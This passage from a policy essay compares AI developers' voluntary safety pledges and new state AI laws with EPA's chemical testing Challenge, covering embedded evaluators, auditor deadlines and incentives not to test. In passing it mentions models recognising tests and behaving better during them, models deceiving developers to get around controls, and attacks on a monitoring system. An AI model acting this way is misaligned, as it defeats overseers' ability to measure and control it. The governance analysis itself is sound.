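Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements in more detail. Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly what conditions it worked under and what it could not examine. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's terms at length. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, but it cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

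A stricter rule applies to conversations with staff. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that someone switched off a safety monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, for example from the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, but it can't report what the engineer said.

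Critics argued that these terms fell well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety group Nightingale pointed out that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed to have permission to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise". He knew how such work had gone because he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, but he also had a grievance.

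OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, called the access "deep" and said it focused on the tools and models that mattered most for checking the company's safety claims. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

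OpenAI's own description strongly supports the critics on access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Mowshowitz's overall judgement was fairer than either side's. He welcomed the program and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners, but concluded that the program did not meet the September pledge. He thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work.

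Even limited access for months is better than what evaluators had in the summer. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. A six-person team with four months can itself read more of the record, if OpenAI shows it the right parts.

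### Whether the accord has an auditor

The accord has no single auditor, and by early December 2026 the six signatories were still working towards a deadline for choosing their own. Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on December 3, with SpaceX attending for Musk's AI business. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, gives the dates they agreed:

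- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will put its internal controls in place.
- By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls. It "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same day to review its compliance.

The White House will therefore have something definite to check for the first time. Anyone can establish whether a company has hired an auditor by a certain date, but not whether it has red-teamed thoroughly. But the signatories have not settled what an auditor must see, how long it must stay or what it may publish, so a company could meet the deadline by hiring a firm on any terms it likes.

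OpenAI has already linked its four assessors to the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying their work supports its commitments to independent assessment. That is plausible because the accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", but each assessor covers only part of OpenAI's controls. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to a general audit. By early December, neither company's assessors had published a full report on their work inside the company.

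The accord gives the White House no penalty to apply if the companies miss these dates. Only a law could provide one. In June 2026, OpenAI itself proposed that Congress turn state AI laws such as California's SB 53 into federal rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

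## How far the chemical record applies to AI pledges

No published work seems to compare the Challenge with AI developers' pledges, so most of what follows is inference from the two records. A few writers have compared AI with chemical regulation more generally. Dodds (2020), in *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation*, applied REACH's principle of "no data no market" to AI as a thought experiment, and warned that he hadn't worked it out in detail. *AI Model Registries* (2024) cites REACH alongside American registers of food plants and medical devices.

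The closest comparison is Elicitation's *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, a newsletter essay whose author signs as Miranda. She starts with PFAS, which DuPont toxicologists linked at low doses to enlarged livers in rats around 1961. The company suppressed the evidence. Most of the essay, though, is about measurement. In the 1970s, US agencies drew very different risk estimates from the same studies because each extrapolated differently from heavily dosed rats to lightly exposed people. In 1983 the National Academy of Sciences recommended separating risk assessment (how harmful something is, and how sure anyone can be) from risk management (what to do about it). Miranda thinks AI developers blur the two. When a company declares a model fit for release, outsiders often can't tell how much its choice of tests determined that conclusion in advance.

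Under the Challenge, at least on paper, sponsors supplied the data and EPA decided what to do about it, whereas under the Seoul commitments a developer runs the tests, chooses the level of risk it considers intolerable, and decides whether its model exceeds that level.

### Where the records look alike

The case for applying the chemical record to AI pledges is that companies in either industry get credit when they sign a pledge and bear the expense when they deliver. Chemical companies sponsored 88% of the chemicals open to them but had finished only 51% of those by July 2007, and EDF's opinion of the program fell only after the deadline had passed. Most AI pledges have no deadline, so critics can't say when a company is late. An exception is the White House accord, whose six signatories agreed to dates in December 2026 and January 2027.

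Companies also tend to use the cheapest evidence the rules allow. In the Challenge, sponsors used read-across from similar chemicals for more than half of the endpoints that might need animal tests. An AI developer can similarly argue that a new model is close enough to the previous one for the earlier results to hold. Chemists had reason to expect isobutane to behave like butane because the molecules are so alike. The AI argument has weaker support because, as the Elicitation essay points out, minor changes to a model can alter how safe it is.

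EPA's reviewers could request more tests but not require them, and they got about half of what they requested. Sponsors refused the rest even though EPA's requests and the sponsors' revised plans were public and anyone willing to take the time could see who had refused. This is a warning for the evaluators now working inside AI companies, whose main leverage is the right to report what a company wouldn't show them. Public reporting may work better on AI developers, because they sell to the public and compete for staff who care about safety, whereas many makers of HPV chemicals sold mainly to other factories.

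Nobody kept an official count of the Challenge's finished data sets, and the only good figures come from EDF's spreadsheet. AI pledges have a similar gap. Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments stop at the end of 2024, and nobody is responsible for updating them.

The favorable part of the record may also apply to AI pledges. The Challenge produced public data on more chemicals in a few years than EPA's test rules had covered in twenty-five. AI developers likewise ran and published safety tests before any law required them to. If a legislature is slow, a voluntary program with gaps can still be better than waiting.

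### One AI pledge counted four ways

Some AI pledges can't be checked by counting. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies promised to treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property and to limit access to staff who need it. An outsider could at best judge how well a company had done this. The promise to publish a safety report with each significant release is easier to check, because an outsider can see whether each report was published.

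Suppose, using invented numbers, that in one year AI companies finish 50 powerful models, keep 12 for internal use and release 38. Signatories make 30 of the released models, but only 24 of those meet the July 2023 pledge's condition of being stronger than anything already on the market. The companies publish reports on 21 of the 24 and on no other models.

| Rate | Chemicals, July 2007 | AI example | Result |
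|---|---|---|---|
| Pledged, out of those open to a pledge | 88% | 24 of 38 released models | 63% |
| Delivered, out of those pledged | 51% | 21 of 24 | 88% |
| Delivered, out of those open to a pledge | 44% | 21 of 38 | 55% |
| Delivered, out of the full list | 34% | 21 of 50 finished models | 42% |

A developer could truthfully say that the industry kept 88% of its promises, and a critic that 58% of powerful models had no report. Both figures also depend on the wording of the pledge. If the September 2023 condition, a model stronger than the company's own best, covered all 30 of the signatories' models, the same 21 reports would mean the industry kept 70% of its promises.

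Counting only the reports published by release day also changes the result. If 15 of the 21 met that deadline, the 88% falls to 63%. The dispute over Google's "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was partly about timing.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, would settle some of these questions. The revised text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including the computing for later fine-tuning. The developer must publish a report by the time it deploys a model, meaning makes it available to a third party for use. Releasing a model mainly so that others can evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. A company in Google's position would therefore have to show that evaluation was the main purpose of its experimental version,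 which would be difficult if anyone could use it for ordinary work.

But the developer keeps some control over the denominator, because a changed model needs a new report only if the change is substantial, and each large developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides that. The 12 internal models in the example would not need public reports either. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state, usually every three months, but the public has no right to see them.

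### Where the comparison breaks down

The most obvious difference is that a chemical doesn't change, so a sound study of isobutane from 1990 is still sound, while a safety report on an AI model describes one version that the company may replace within months. The OECD countries had also agreed on a set of tests before the Challenge started. Governments and developers have not agreed on one for AI, so nobody can say what a complete data set for a model would contain.

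AI safety tests are also less reliable than chemical tests. Some AI models can recognise a test and may behave better during it, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring how a rat's liver responds to a dose. A toxicologist who finds no harm at a high dose also has good reason to expect none at a lower one, but developers have no comparable theory for predicting how a model will respond to a request that nobody tried. Predicting the effects of low doses can still be very uncertain, though. The Elicitation essay describes a long dispute over whether very low doses of radiation do any harm, in which the choice of assumption can change the estimated risk by orders of magnitude.

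These differences make AI pledges harder to check than chemical ones, so they don't make the chemical record more reassuring. The short life of AI models does help in one way, because a developer that releases several models a year builds up a record that outsiders can respond to before the next release. Chemical sponsors had about six years to produce one data set per chemical, and by the time critics knew who was late, the program was nearly over.

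The AI pledge also involved far fewer companies. EPA wrote to more than 900 companies, and over 300 took part, while six signed the White House accord. With so few developers, regulators can practically oversee each company as a whole. A 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment argues for this approach and suggests that regulation could apply once a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount. Regulation would then also cover matters that no test of a single model could reveal, such as whether the company monitors for insiders who might sabotage critical safety systems.

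Some chemicals became orphans because rival producers disputed who should pay for the tests. AI differs here too, because a frontier model normally has one developer, which can't wait for someone else to pay. The nearest AI equivalent to an orphan is a model from a company that never signed a pledge, or one that outsiders modified after its developer published the weights.

But having few developers can make each pledge more fragile. Sponsors in the Challenge kept selling their chemicals while they tested them, so a late study never held up a product. An AI developer that promises to test before release may have to delay a launch while its rivals go ahead, and the delay could cost far more than the tests. Anthropic's decision to make its pause pledge depend on its lead over competitors illustrates this pressure.

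The last difference is public attention. AI is already a major political issue, whereas EDF had to buy a newspaper advertisement to tell people which chemical companies had refused to test. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their midterm vote. It also reports that House members from both parties have formed a caucus that plans to help investigate AI malfunctions.

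Public attention works best on visible events. The attack on Hugging Face led to outside investigations and training pauses within weeks. Tests that companies never ran are much less visible, as are harms that build up slowly, which are Miranda's main worry. Peter Sandman, a risk communication expert she quotes, argues that experts attend to hazard and ignore outrage, while the public does the reverse. Missing reports can still cause some outrage. For example, 60 British parliamentarians complained about Google's late report, but they did so five months after the release.

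### The incentive not to know

Section 8(e) of TSCA requires a company to tell EPA promptly when it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its chemical presents a substantial risk. It doesn't require the company to look for such information, so a company that never runs a fertility study has no results from one to report.

As an invented example, suppose a study costs $200,000 and has a one in ten chance of revealing a harm that would cost the company $5 million in lost sales, lawsuits and new controls. The expected cost of running the study is $700,000, less than a third of which is the laboratory's bill. A company that doesn't run the study avoids the whole amount, at least for a while. The calculation leaves out the benefit of finding a problem early, before more people are exposed and have grounds to sue. For a chemical that will sell in large amounts for many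 years, that benefit could easily outweigh the expected cost.

EPA's October 1999 promise to limit liability for old studies reduced a company's legal risk in disclosing what it already knew, but it did not cover the results of new tests.

It is hard to tell whether fear of liability stopped sponsors from testing. The arguments for skipping tests that Bishop and colleagues counted were technical, but a company worried about lawsuits would be unlikely to say so in a test plan that EPA was going to post online. Internal company records would be better evidence.

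The same goes for AI developers. Some have let outsiders see embarrassing results, as Anthropic did with METR's attacks on its monitoring system, but those disclosures can't show how often a company decided against a test because of what it might find.

The new state laws have a similar trigger to section 8(e). In New York, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or of learning enough to reasonably believe it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has nearly the same rule in its engrossed text, which predates the version the governor signed. A developer that monitors its AI agents closely will learn of more incidents, and have more to report, than one that doesn't.

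Both texts avoid the problem in one important case. They count it as an incident when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but not when this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out deception. A company can therefore test for deception without having to report what it finds. The other kinds of incident all involve actual harm, mostly death or injury, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which physically hurt nobody, might not qualify.

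New York also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A company that hadn't looked for a danger could honestly say that it had found no sign of one. A court would have to decide whether that statement was reasonable, and its decision might depend on what the company had promised to look for.

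### Which AI laws compel testing

Some people see voluntary pledges as a step towards law. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that lawmakers need evidence that a practice works before they make it compulsory. He cites US environmental review, which has held up clean energy projects for years, as a cautionary example.

The Challenge is a discouraging precedent because Congress didn't change EPA's testing powers until 2016, 18 years after the program began. AI law has moved faster. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, two and a half years after the first White House commitments. New York's legislators gave a reason for acting that was similar to EDF's. They found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers gave the public consistent and sufficient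 information.

| Law | In force | Does it compel testing? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | Yes, including adversarial testing | The EU's AI Office can evaluate models itself |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Not directly; developers publish a framework and report incidents | No required audit |
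| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Only through the developer's own framework | State office reviews frameworks; no required audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Only through the developer's own framework | Yearly independent audit |

The EU law is the only one of the four that directly requires testing. Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires developers to evaluate their models with standardised, up-to-date methods and to document their adversarial testing. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. EPA had nothing like this in the Challenge. Article 55's weakness is that it doesn't list specific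 tests. REACH sets out what a company must submit at each production volume, while Article 55 relies on methods that researchers are still developing.

California chose a disclosure law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the main duties as publishing a framework for managing risk and reporting certain safety incidents. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". Similarly, California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states that legislators intended to create more transparency, but that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

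New York goes a little further. A large developer, one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how it uses third parties to assess that. The state doesn't require specific tests, but a company that promises a test in its framework must run it.

This resembles EPA's enforceable consent agreements with chemical companies, but EPA negotiated the content of those agreements, while an AI developer writes its own framework and can rewrite it. After a material change, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could probably still have dropped its pause pledge under this law, as long as it explained why. A developer's safest legal strategy may be to promise less, just as a sponsor's cheapest strategy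 in the Challenge was to propose fewer new tests.

New York's new AI office will oversee the large developers, and according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a new research center at Binghamton University will independently evaluate AI systems and help review the companies' frameworks. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026. From 2028 the AI office must publish a yearly report on safety incidents, but it will anonymize and combine the figures, so readers won't be able to compare companies.

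The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, those maximum fines are 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same maximum fines for Illinois. Late sponsors in the Challenge, however, faced no penalty at all.

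Illinois added the audit, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. Under the engrossed text, the auditor must get all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The rule on financial interests could affect a firm like Accenture, which has business ties to Anthropic, if Illinois interprets it broadly enough.

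However, the audit checks whether the developer complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules. An auditor would catch a company that promised ten tests and ran nine, but would have less basis to fault one that promised three weak tests and ran them all. Illinois also requires developers to publish their test summaries in a machine-readable format. The Challenge's submissions were hard to compare because they lacked a common format.

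The federal government also has some power over releases, though its basis is unclear. According to a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, export controls kept Anthropic's Claude Fable off the market for weeks, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 after a reported request from the White House. The government was acting under a process an executive order had set up, but according to the commentary, nobody knows what made the models too dangerous or what would have made them safe enough. Holding back a product is a much stronger threat than a test rule, but sponsors in the Challenge at least knew which six endpoints EPA wanted data on.

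Congress could strengthen or weaken the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that two members introduced in July 2026, would have barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.
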